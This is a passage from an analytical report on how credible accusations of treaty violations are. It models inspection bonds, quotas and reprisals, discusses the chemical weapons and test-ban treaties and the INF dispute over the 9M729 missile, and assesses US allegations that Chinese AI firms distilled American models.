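Suppose an accuser gives probability *q* to a violation and can demand an inspection. Inspectors confirm a true charge with probability *d* and, to keep things simple, never confirm a false one. Let *G* now stand for what the accuser gains if they uphold its charge. *H* is still what it gains from the inspection itself, such as a look at its rival's secrets. If the inspectors don't uphold the charge, the accuser loses its bond, *b*. The charge succeeds with probability *q* × *d*, so the accuser makes it when

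*q* × *d* × *G* + *H* ≥ (1 − *q* × *d*) × *b*, which means *q* ≥ (*b* − *H*) / (*d* × (*G* + *b*))

A bond no larger than *H* deters nobody, because the right-hand side is then zero or less. Even an accuser that knew its rival was innocent would accuse it and pay the bond.

The next table shows how confident an accuser must be that a violation occurred before it will risk its bond. It uses illustrative values of 10 for *G* and 1 for *H*.

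| Bond | Minimum *q* if *d* is 70% | Minimum *q* if *d* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 22% | 38% |
| 5 | 38% | 67% |
| 10 | 64.3% | No charge is worth making |

In the running example, *q* is about 2% without an alarm and 64% after one. With *d* at 70%, a bond of 3 therefore stops an opportunist from accusing without an alarm but still lets a faithful accuser report one. Every charge then follows an alarm, so other governments can treat it as 64% likely to be true, however many opportunists there are. Without a bond, a charge was only 16% likely to be true when half of all accusers were opportunists. A bond of 10 is too large because it raises the minimum *q* to 64.3%, slightly too high for a faithful accuser to report an alarm.

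Any bond between about 1.2 and 9.9 separates the two cases, but smaller bonds in that range are better. In the running example, an inspection is worthwhile if a violation is more than 12.5% likely, and a bond of about 2 leads the accuser to make an accusation at almost the same threshold. A bond of 3 also stops accusations that are 12.5% to 22% likely to be true, even though these are worth inspecting.

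The last column of the table shows how the accused can use a bond to deter a true accusation. If it can shield enough of the site to reduce *d* to 40%, a bond of 5 silences the faithful accuser. Hiding evidence well makes a guilty state less likely to be caught and its accuser more likely to lose the bond.

A treaty would probably have to set the same bond for everyone, although *H* differs between accusers. An honest state that gains nothing from the inspection itself will report an alarm only if the bond is below about 8.1. A bond that low won't stop an opportunist whose *H* is above about 7.8, so no single bond works if such opportunists are common.

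Even a well-chosen bond is expensive for honest states. Inspectors would uphold only 45% of a faithful accuser's charges (64% × 70%), because some alarms are false and some visits miss real violations, so the accuser would lose its bond the other 55% of the time. If the bond deters every charge made without an alarm, then every accuser that loses its bond had an alarm. The other parties would therefore be tempted to refund it, but opportunists who expected refunds would start accusing again.

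### Quotas as a price

Under a quota, each inspection an accuser requests leaves it with fewer to use later. A state that may request only one inspection a year gives up the chance to check a better lead later that year.

Suppose each month is a new case in the running example. For an opportunist with the payoffs above and no bond, an inspection is worth about 5.5 after an alarm and 1.2 without one. If it could request an inspection every month, it would, and only one request in eight would follow an alarm. If it had only one request for the year, it would do better to wait for an alarm, and would use the request without one only in the last month, if there had been no alarm all year.

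| Requests allowed each year | Share of requests that follow an alarm | Share of alarms that lead to an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 53% |
| 3 | 48% | 96% |
| 7 | 21% | Nearly 100% |
| 12 | 12.5% | 100% |

A small quota makes each request more informative but leaves some alarms unchecked. It also limits the harm opportunists can do, since they can collect *H* only as often as the quota allows. But the accused can cheat safely once the visits are used up, as in Dresher's game.

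In the test-ban talks of 1962 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious seismic events on Soviet territory, and lowered its demand from as many as 20 visits a year to seven. The Soviet Union, which regarded the visits as a cover for spying, offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests.

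In the illustration, raising the quota from three visits to seven lets the accuser check very few additional alarms, and nearly all the extra visits follow no alarm. This seems to favour the Soviet position because the illustration assumes an average of only 1.5 alarms a year. If ten earthquakes a year looked like possible explosions, three visits would leave at least seven of them unchecked. The right number of visits therefore depended on how well seismologists could tell earthquakes from explosions and on how much a visit would reveal about other Soviet secrets.

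The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons show that rivals can agree on inspection quotas. The 1991 treaty allowed each side 15 visits a year to check declared data and 10 to check the number of warheads on missiles. New START, its successor, allowed 18 a year in all. A state could request a visit without accusing the other side of cheating, so if inspectors found nothing wrong, nobody had made a false accusation or had to decide whether the request was abusive. However, these visits were to declared sites, so they couldn't settle a suspicion about a secret one.

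### The rules in two treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party can request a challenge inspection at a place the accuser chooses. The accused may get only 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) votes to stop it. Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), which isn't yet in force, an inspection takes place only if that treaty's own executive council votes for it.

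| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | "All appropriate information" behind the concern | Data from the monitoring network, national technical means or both |
| Vote before the inspection | Three-quarters of all council members can stop it | At least 30 council members must approve it |
| Time limit for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Grounds for refusal | The request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope | None needed |
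| Possible penalties for abuse | Paying some or all of the inspection's costs | Paying for preparations; losing the right to request inspections or to sit on the council for a time |

The chemical council has 41 members, and 31 of them would have to vote against an inspection to stop it. Tucker (2002) calls such a vote extremely unlikely in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a report on a workshop of 28 experts. Absent members in effect support the inspection. So do the accuser and the accused if they have seats, because neither may take part in the decision. An accuser so needs only 11 members not to vote against the inspection. On the test-ban council, which would have 51 seats, the accuser would need 30 votes in favor, and every absence would in effect count against the inspection.

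The test-ban council would have more evidence to consider. A request has to rest on technical data, so an agent's report alone wouldn't be enough. The accused also has 72 hours to offer an explanation. The chemical convention sets no standard of evidence. According to Tucker, a "concern" is enough, and the accuser doesn't have to reveal its sources. Member states did agree on examples of what a request might include, which appear in the OPCW's *Notification Formats in Challenge Inspection* (1997).

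A slow vote does less harm under the test-ban treaty because, although aftershocks fade, an underground explosion leaves a cavity that nobody can move. The treaty's inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. Chemicals and documents are easier to remove. Even without a long vote, the accused state can wait up to 108 hours after chemical weapons inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. In the meantime, the inspectors may watch the exits but may not search private cars. During one trial inspection, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could check only the large trucks and tankers. These delays lower *d* in the bond formula.

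The test-ban treaty lists penalties for an accuser if the council refuses its request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for the same reason. The council can stop an inspection by majority vote after receiving the inspectors' progress report, which is due within 25 days. If the inspection is completed, the council must still consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one, but to penalize the accuser it would have to rely on the treaty's general powers to punish violations.

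### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each member state the right to request a challenge inspection of another. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites this right as a precedent for AI agreements but notes that no state has ever used it.

Some countries have suspected violations but not requested inspections. Tucker points out in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that the United States publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without requesting an inspection of any of them. Cuba also didn't request one when it accused the United States of a violation at Guantanamo Bay.

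Some accusers may not have believed their own charges enough to test them, but the governments that bombed Syria in 2018 presumably believed that it had chemical weapons. The coalition, led by the United States, bombed Syrian sites on 14 April in response to a chemical attack at Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

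Tucker gives several reasons why a faithful accuser might hold back. It may have to reveal intelligence, because inspectors need precise information to search well. Participants in the 2002 workshop expected anything shown to the council to leak. The inspectors may also find nothing, and the accused may retaliate by demanding to inspect a sensitive site in the accuser's own country. Finally, requesting an inspection is a confrontation, which a government can avoid by raising its concerns in private.

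Tucker also lists the risk that the council will block the request. Blocking takes 31 votes, so this can't be a major obstacle, and another episode from Syria makes it look even less important. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes a 2013 decision that instructed inspectors to visit any site a member state linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The OPCW's director-general could decline if the visit seemed unwarranted, but the council couldn't stop it. No state ever used this right. Instead, the OPCW investigated through special missions that Syria had agreed to.

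Trapp thinks that states found formal requests too politically risky, and that a badly conducted investigation could have damaged the procedure itself. States also had a milder alternative in the special missions, and the Syrian case doesn't show whether the risks or this alternative mattered more. The missions had a serious weakness because they depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, which left them open to charges of bias.

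In the bond model, *b* includes the embarrassment of a failed search and any retaliation that follows, even though no treaty mentions them. Exposing an agent is worse, because the accuser bears that loss even if the inspectors uphold its charge. With the illustrative numbers, a faithful accuser stays silent if it would lose more than about 9.9 from a failed search, or more than about 5.5 whatever the result. The convention's official penalty is at most the cost of the inspection, so these unofficial losses are a much more likely reason for the silence.

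A formal bond would further discourage states from requesting challenge inspections, which they are already too reluctant to do. The longer they go without requesting one, the more hostile the next request will look. Tucker proposes using the inspections for minor questions at first, such as whether a state should have declared a particular plant. Participants in the 2002 workshop thought one or two a year would be good for the convention. An annual allowance like New START's might help, because using it would seem normal.

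### Filters before an inspection, penalties after it

If the council blocks an abusive request, the accused avoids the inspection and the accuser doesn't get *H*. But the council has to vote before anyone has looked at the site. Suppose it blocks 70% of charges made without an alarm, but also 10% of those backed by one. In the running example, a charge from an accuser of unknown type that passes the vote is then 31% likely to be true, up from 16%. If members vote with their allies instead, a charge that passes is no more likely to be true than it was before the vote.

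Rules can delay the penalty for a false accusation until inspectors report their findings, but those findings concern the accused, so a clean inspection doesn't prove that the accuser acted in bad faith. The council could establish that only from the accuser's own intelligence records.

The council will rarely get proof of bad faith. If it could prove bad faith in only one in ten of the charges that opportunists make without an alarm, the penalty would have to be about 12, instead of 1.2, to deter them. But penalizing only proven bad faith would leave faithful accusers with little to fear from an honest mistake, as long as the council didn't confuse mistakes with lies.

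Both treaties leave a council of governments to judge whether a request was abusive. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 of its 41 members, for decisions of substance, and the accuser may take part in the review. Member states adopted the OPCW's *Illustrative List of Objective Indicators to Facilitate the Executive Council* (1997) to help with this judgement, but because the list is only illustrative, much is still left to the members' discretion.

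The council's record on Syria suggests that its members would struggle to agree on whether an accuser was sincere. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. According to Trapp, the United States and three other countries proposed a decision that blamed Syria, while Iran and Russia proposed one that questioned the investigation, and the council failed to agree.

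An independent judge might do better. For AI agreements, Scher suggests search warrants approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. A judge wouldn't have to vote with a bloc, but the host could reject any candidate who seemed likely to approve searches.

### Would a great power pay?

A fine deters an accuser only if the accuser expects to pay it. With a bond of 3, an opportunist without an alarm stays silent only if it thinks it has at least a 40% chance of losing the money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November, largely because the United States hadn't paid its full contribution. If the OPCW can't collect dues from its largest contributor, it probably couldn't collect a fine from that country either.

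Taking the bond before the inspection would solve that problem, but it might still be too small. One inspection would cost far less than the OPCW's entire annual budget of €83 million, and a great power might gladly pay for one to see inside a rival's weapons laboratory. In the model, this is a bond smaller than *H*.

The test-ban treaty's other penalties don't require the accuser to pay anything. If a state's right to request inspections is suspended, the council can ignore its requests. Suppose a new case like the running example arises in each period, and an accuser loses this right for some number of periods whenever inspectors don't uphold its charge. The table shows what an opportunist with the earlier payoffs (*G* of 10, *H* of 1 and no bond) would gain per period on average.

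| Length of suspension | Accusing whenever it can | Accusing only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.69 |
| 2 periods | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 4 periods | 0.36 | 0.54 |

A two-period suspension is just long enough to make the opportunist wait for an alarm before accusing. A longer suspension never gives a faithful accuser a reason to stop reporting alarms altogether, because the accuser can lose only the right to report them, whereas a bond that is too large would silence it. But the faithful accuser would spend about 12% of its time suspended under the two-period rule and 22% under a four-period rule. Any violation it detected while suspended would go unreported unless another state took it up, and an ally could also take up a suspended opportunist's accusations.

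The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over chemical attacks by Bashar al-Assad's government and restored them in July 2026, after his fall, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). But Syria was isolated and contributed little to the budget. A great power could respond to a suspension by withholding its dues or leaving the treaty, and council members would know this when they voted.

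## What should others infer when the accused refuses or accuses back?

Other governments can learn something from whether the accused admits the violation, denies it, opens the suspected site, refuses to open it, or accuses its accuser of something else.

An admission is strong evidence because an innocent state has almost no reason to make one, while a denial, like China's over the alleged nuclear test, is almost no evidence either way. How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how many innocent states would also refuse, for example to protect military secrets. The next table continues the running example with another illustrative assumption, that every guilty state refuses.

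| Share of innocent states that would refuse | Violation after a refusal, accuser of unknown type | Violation after a refusal, faithful accuser |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 97% |
| 20% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 28% | 78% |
| 100% | 16% | 64% |

An offer to open the site lowers the probability of a violation, though a guilty state may also offer after removing the evidence. If 80% of innocent states and 20% of guilty ones would make the offer, the offer alone lowers the probability from 16% to about 5%.

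### When innocent states refuse too

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, work out how many innocent states would refuse when refusal could lead to an attack. Their game runs as follows:

1. A state secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it doesn't build one, it can open its facilities and prove it.
2. If it keeps them closed, its enemy receives an intelligence report, which is right with a probability that both sides know.
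3. The enemy decides whether to attack.

The state's best outcome, worth 1, is to have a bomb and not be attacked. Having no bomb and not being attacked is worth *w*, being attacked without a bomb is worth *r*, and losing a bomb to an attack is worth 0. Opening the facilities lowers the state's payoff by *c*, which is low for some states and so high for others that they would rather be attacked than open. The enemy doesn't know which kind of state it faces.

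A high-cost state never opens. In equilibrium, a low-cost state opens if

*c* < (chance of a mistaken attack if it refuses) × (*w* − *r*)

In one worked example, *w* is 0.15, *r* is 0.10, and *c* is 0.015 for the 10% of states with a low cost. The intelligence is right 80% of the time. A state without a bomb that refuses to open then has a 50% chance of being attacked, an expected loss of 0.025. This is more than 0.015, so a low-cost state without a bomb opens.

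A refusal therefore shows that the state has a lot to lose by opening, not that it has a bomb. Such states build one with probability 82%, so a refusal raises the probability of a bomb only from 74% to 82%. If the enemy's intelligence then correctly reports that there is no bomb, the probability falls to 53%. With the payoffs in the example, that is exactly the enemy's threshold for attacking, and the enemy attacks 37.5% of the time. A state without a bomb can thus be attacked even when the intelligence about it is right.

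The next table applies the model's formulas to other levels of accuracy, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance of attack on a refusing state without a bomb | Do low-cost states open? | Probability of a bomb before a refusal | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | Yes | 57% | 63% |
| 80% | 50% | Yes | 74% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | No | 11% | 11% |
| 95% | 4% | No | 6% | 6% |

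When intelligence is very accurate, few states risk building a bomb, and the enemy never attacks after a report of no bomb. Refusing is then so safe that innocent states refuse even if complying would do them little harm, so others learn nothing from a refusal. Below about 86% accuracy, better intelligence makes a bomb more likely, because the enemy attacks less often after a report of no bomb.

These results depend on strong assumptions, especially that opening fully proves innocence and that some states would rather suffer an attack than open. Jelnov and colleagues think Saddam Hussein may have had that preference. They also note evidence that he didn't expect an invasion, and that he may have wanted Iran to think he had the weapons. Each of these explanations fits his refusal to cooperate fully.

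*Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) presents a second model, in which a state loses nothing by opening its facilities to inspection. If everyone knew that the state wanted to avoid an attack, a refusal would prove guilt. But the state may be a "provocateur", which hopes for an unjustified attack because it would bring sympathy abroad and support at home. In one example, 14% of states are provocateurs and intelligence is 90% accurate. After a refusal, the chance that the state has a bomb is 86%. If intelligence then reports no bomb, the chance falls to 40%, and the enemy still attacks half the time.

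Outsiders should ask whether the accused could have shown its innocence without giving up much. Refusing a visit under managed access, which would have protected its other secrets, is more suspicious than refusing to open everything.

### A charge in return

If guilty and innocent states both respond to an accusation by accusing back, the counter-accusation is not evidence about whether the original accusation is true. In the running example, the probability of the first violation stays at 16%. If 90% of guilty states but only 60% of innocent ones accuse back, a counter-accusation raises that probability to 22%.

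A counter-accusation can still help the accused by dividing its audience. Suppose other governments want to blame whichever state is more likely to have cheated. After the first charge, they think the accused is 16% likely to have cheated and the accuser 10% likely. An equally doubtful charge in return raises the accuser's figure to 16% as well. Governments that would rather not take sides then have a reason not to, and each side's friends have a charge to repeat against the other. Innocent and guilty states benefit equally, so both have reason to counter-accuse.

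The accusation and the counter-accusation are separate questions. If they are independent and each is 16% likely to be true, there is a 71% chance that neither state cheated and a 2.6% chance that both did. The chance that both did would be higher if one state had cheated in response to the other's cheating.

A counter-accusation can indirectly weaken the first charge, because a state that is cheating may accuse others to cover its own breach. If proof of the accuser's violation raised the probability that it is an opportunist from 50% to 80%, the probability that its charge is true would fall from 16% to about 12%. This effect matters only if the charge depends on the accuser's word.

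### The dispute over the 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It allowed test flights over those distances from a fixed launcher on the ground if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The United States accused Russia of exploiting this exception to develop a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

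*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes the alleged method. According to Coats, Russia first flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

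Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. Coats said Russia had spent five years denying wrongdoing, demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation, and making false charges in return. An innocent state might have done much the same, since it would also need details to answer the charge.

Two other parts of his account are more informative. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after Washington published its name, and it never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. But this is the accuser's version, and states also keep legal missiles secret.

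Russia's own charges were that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles, that target missiles used in American defence tests had banned ranges, and that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three, and none was relevant to how far the 9M729 could fly.

In *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (January 2018), the former American diplomat Steven Pifer proposed resolving the dispute by having the Russian military exhibit the missile and explain its characteristics. Russia held a display on 23 January 2019, but the United States and most of its allies stayed away. Foreign observers saw a mobile launcher and a separate missile container. According to Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, it is unclear whether either held a 9M729.

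Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge of the talks, had already objected that a static display couldn't verify the missile's range (The Moscow Times, *US Rejects Russian Offer to Save INF Missile Treaty*, 2019). Each side also proposed a test flight. Thompson rejected Russia's because Russia would have chosen the missile and the fuel, according to NTD's *US Rejects Russia’s ‘Proof’ of Compliance With Arms Treaty*.

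Her objection was sound, because a guilty state could have staged the display almost as easily as an innocent one. Letting the Americans pick a missile at random from a deployed unit would have made a test more convincing, but a short flight still wouldn't have proved that the missile couldn't fly farther.

The display still had some value. The analysis *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) found that the briefing contained new information and that it was now up to the United States to demonstrate its case. PONARS Eurasia's *Russia Enters a Treacherous New Post-Arms Control World* argues that the display could have been a first step towards defusing the crisis if Russia had held it two years earlier. An early display would also have been better evidence of innocence, because even a guilty state facing a deadline has reason to show something harmless.

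On 4 December 2018, NATO members joined the United States in alleging a material breach. European members had persuaded Washington to give Russia 60 days to destroy the missiles before the United States began to withdraw from the treaty. These governments wanted to keep the treaty and had a lot to lose from its collapse, so their support for the allegation is fairly good evidence of a breach if they saw the underlying intelligence.

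Washington also had a motive to leave the treaty, because most of China's missiles were in the range that the treaty banned for the United States. Russia called the charge a pretext. Washington's motive is a good reason to discount its word, but it doesn't explain why European governments that wanted to keep the treaty endorsed the charge.

The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019. That month the Russian defence ministry accused it of working towards banned missiles since 2017, and on 4 March Russia suspended its own obligations. The United States formally withdrew on 2 August and tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later. The test shows that the Americans had made preparations, but not that they had produced or flown a banned missile while the treaty was in force.

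### How one false alarm can start a run of reprisals

A state that believes its rival has cheated may break the agreement in return. Under tit-for-tat, each state complies at first and then copies what it last saw the other do. If neither ever made a mistake, both would comply forever.

Suppose state A mistakenly detects a violation by state B and retaliates by breaking the agreement in the next period. B detects this real breach and retaliates in the following period, when A has gone back to complying. The two keep taking turns retaliating until one fails to detect the other's breach.

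With the running example's intelligence, each state notices 80% of breaches, so a run lasts for an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 reprisals, ignoring new false alarms. Let *p* be the share of periods in which a state is in breach. In the long run

*p* = 0.80 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20%

Each state breaks the agreement a fifth of the time, although neither ever meant to cheat first.

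More forgiving states answer only some of the breaches they see, which shortens the runs but weakens deterrence. If they answer a share *m* of those breaches, cheating raises the chance of a reprisal by only 0.75 × *m*. The last column of the table shows how much a reprisal must hurt to deter a state from cheating once, as a multiple of the state's gain from cheating.

| Share of apparent breaches answered | Average reprisals in a run | Share of periods in breach | Loss needed to deter cheating |
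|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 20% | 1.3 times the gain |
| 75% | 2.5 | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.7 | 4% | 2.7 times |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.5% | 5.3 times |

If a reprisal would hurt a cheating state twice as much as cheating helped it, states could ignore one in four apparent breaches and still deter cheating, but they could not ignore half.

Checking before retaliating works better than forgiving at random. Suppose inspectors at the right site confirm 70% of real breaches and 1% of false alarms, and states retaliate only after a confirmation. Each state is then in breach only about 0.1% of the time, and deterrence is as strong as when states retaliate against 75% of apparent breaches. This requires that the accused let inspectors in and that retaliation can wait for their findings.

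When states announce their reprisals, as the United States and Russia did in suspending the INF Treaty, the other side can't miss them, so a run of reprisals under strict tit-for-tat never ends. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites a related model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky in which a player doesn't know whether the other side or its own predecessors started a conflict. In that model, conflict comes in cycles because players occasionally try a peaceful move to see whether the other side responds.

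### When the culprit is in doubt

Nobody doubted that the 9M729 missile was Russian, but a victim of sabotage or hacking may not know whom to accuse. In 1998, American investigators initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out.

Baliga and colleagues model a defender facing several potential attackers. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether it was attacked and by whom, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty. It can err by raising a false alarm, missing an attack, or blaming the wrong attacker.

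If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less to fear from retaliation, so they attack more often too. Some also imitate the main suspect. American authorities say, for example, that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Reducing false alarms always improves deterrence in this model, because an alarm then justifies a firmer response. Better detection can make things worse if it reveals attacks without showing who made them. In one imagined case, Iran starts to detect Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but they look Saudi:

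1. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate for apparently Saudi attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks at every opportunity, instead of half of them.
3. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran becomes less sure about those as well and stops retaliating altogether.
4. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, up from 80%.

Finding proof of guilt in some attacks can lead to more attacks, even with a single suspect. Suppose an alarm sounds in 75% of attacks and in 25% of cases without an attack. With the example's payoffs, the suspect attacks a quarter of the time. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that proves guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence, so the defender hesitates, and the suspect attacks a third of the time.

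The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. It should threaten to retaliate more after some signals than it would later want to, but it may do best to retaliate less after especially ambiguous ones. This is because an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm once the policy has deterred most attacks. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) therefore recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. This forbearance is better than ignoring a fixed share of breaches, because a clearly identified culprit can't count on being forgiven.

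### Handling two charges at once

Agreements could require the accuser to raise a charge in private first. An innocent state could then explain itself before it had a public position to defend. A private counter-accusation wouldn't divide an audience, so it would more often reflect a real concern.

Private talks also give a guilty state time. According to Coats, the United States had approached Russia repeatedly since 2013, but Russia finished its flight tests by 2015 and had deployed several battalions of the missile by late 2018. A treaty could limit this delay by requiring that any charge unresolved after, say, 60 days go to the inspectorate.

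Once each state has accused the other, the inspectorate could open a separate case for each accusation, with its own evidence, timetable and finding. It could then find that both states had cheated, and neither state could delay one case by prolonging the other. The INF Treaty had no independent body that could do this. Its dispute commission consisted of the parties themselves and last met in December 2017.

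The parties could still negotiate access to both sites together. For example, Russia might have shown more of the 9M729 if the United States had opened its missile-defence launchers to Russian inspectors. Reciprocal visits can also make a refusal more informative. In the earlier example, an innocent state refused full access because it would lose 6 by exposing its secrets and only 5 by refusing. If it gained 2 from seeing its accuser's site, its net loss from opening would be 4, and it would accept. If this reduced the share of innocent states that refuse from 50% to 20%, then by the first table in this section, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 16% to 49%, instead of to 28%.

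Such visits help only if each side can see what it needs to check the charge. So the accuser should say in advance what it needs to see and which results would lead it to withdraw the charge. If it won't, the accused has less reason to open its site, and others have less reason to treat a refusal as a sign of cheating.

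## How credible are current US and Chinese allegations about AI?

The United States and China have no AI treaty with each other, so their current accusations concern American export controls, American companies' terms of service, and spying. There is no inspectorate that both governments accept to investigate these charges. The charges therefore show how each state accuses and replies now, but they are poor evidence of how either would behave under an agreement, which might penalise false charges and let inspectors confirm true ones.

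### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The accusation appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

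According to the agencies, these companies have taken billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024. They allegedly used proxies called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

The agencies gave enough detail for outsiders to check parts of the charge, and one part fails. They allege that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could therefore have used outputs from those two models only in later versions, and only after the period the agencies give.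 The error is a good reason to doubt how carefully the agencies checked their list, but a weak reason to doubt that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models at all.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research. The figure is incomplete, as the agencies say, but that doesn't show where the data came from. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that the figure had convinced markets that a leading model could be cheap, which gave Washington a commercial reason to attack it.

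Chinese researchers' own documents provide better support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and building 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In another, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained systems on American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

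These papers are close to admissions, and their authors had no reason to invent the work to help Washington. They confirm that Chinese developers, including some at one of the six companies, have trained models on the outputs of American models. They don't confirm the alleged scale. Even if each of the 10,750 examples ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 11 million tokens, or roughly 1% of a billion. The papers also don't show that anyone used false accounts, or support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

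American AI companies hold most of the records that could show this, because they can see who sent which requests. Publishing the records might reveal how the companies detect distillation, which is an innocent reason to keep them private. But these companies also compete with the six companies they would be accusing. If the agencies got their information from the American companies, those companies' endorsement would add little to the charge.

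The claim about the Chinese government is the least well supported. Reuters found that official documents encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models. The government could know that Chinese companies use distillation, a common technique, without knowing that they disguise their accounts.

### Disputing the fact or disputing the rule

China's foreign and commerce ministries replied differently. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but mainly defended distillation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson called the technique common and neutral, said that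 some American companies have distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms.

The commerce ministry had made a similar case in July, when American officials were reportedly considering sanctions. It added that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). This timing would be a good argument against the charge that a company copied a particular rival model released that month, but not against the charge that it trained on older American models.

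Outsiders can learn little about the specific allegations from either reply. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that the foreign ministry addressed none of the claims about individual companies, and that no company is publicly known to have rebutted them. A guilty company would avoid the details, but an innocent one might also do so to keep its training methods secret.

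The commerce ministry's defence matters more because it concerns whether distillation is cheating. Washington and Beijing could agree on what Alibaba's engineers did and still disagree about that. Distillation isn't illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same unless it gives permission. Those terms are contracts between a company and its users, and the Chinese government never agreed to them.

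More evidence can't settle that kind of disagreement. A probability of cheating has no clear meaning until the parties agree on what counts as cheating, and an inspectorate could report only what had happened. The two governments may already agree on part of a rule. In July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments. The two governments would still have to decide whether disguising an account to get round a company's restrictions is theft, a breach of contract or neither.

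The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Proof that a company had distilled an American model would not show which view was right.

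### Smuggled chips

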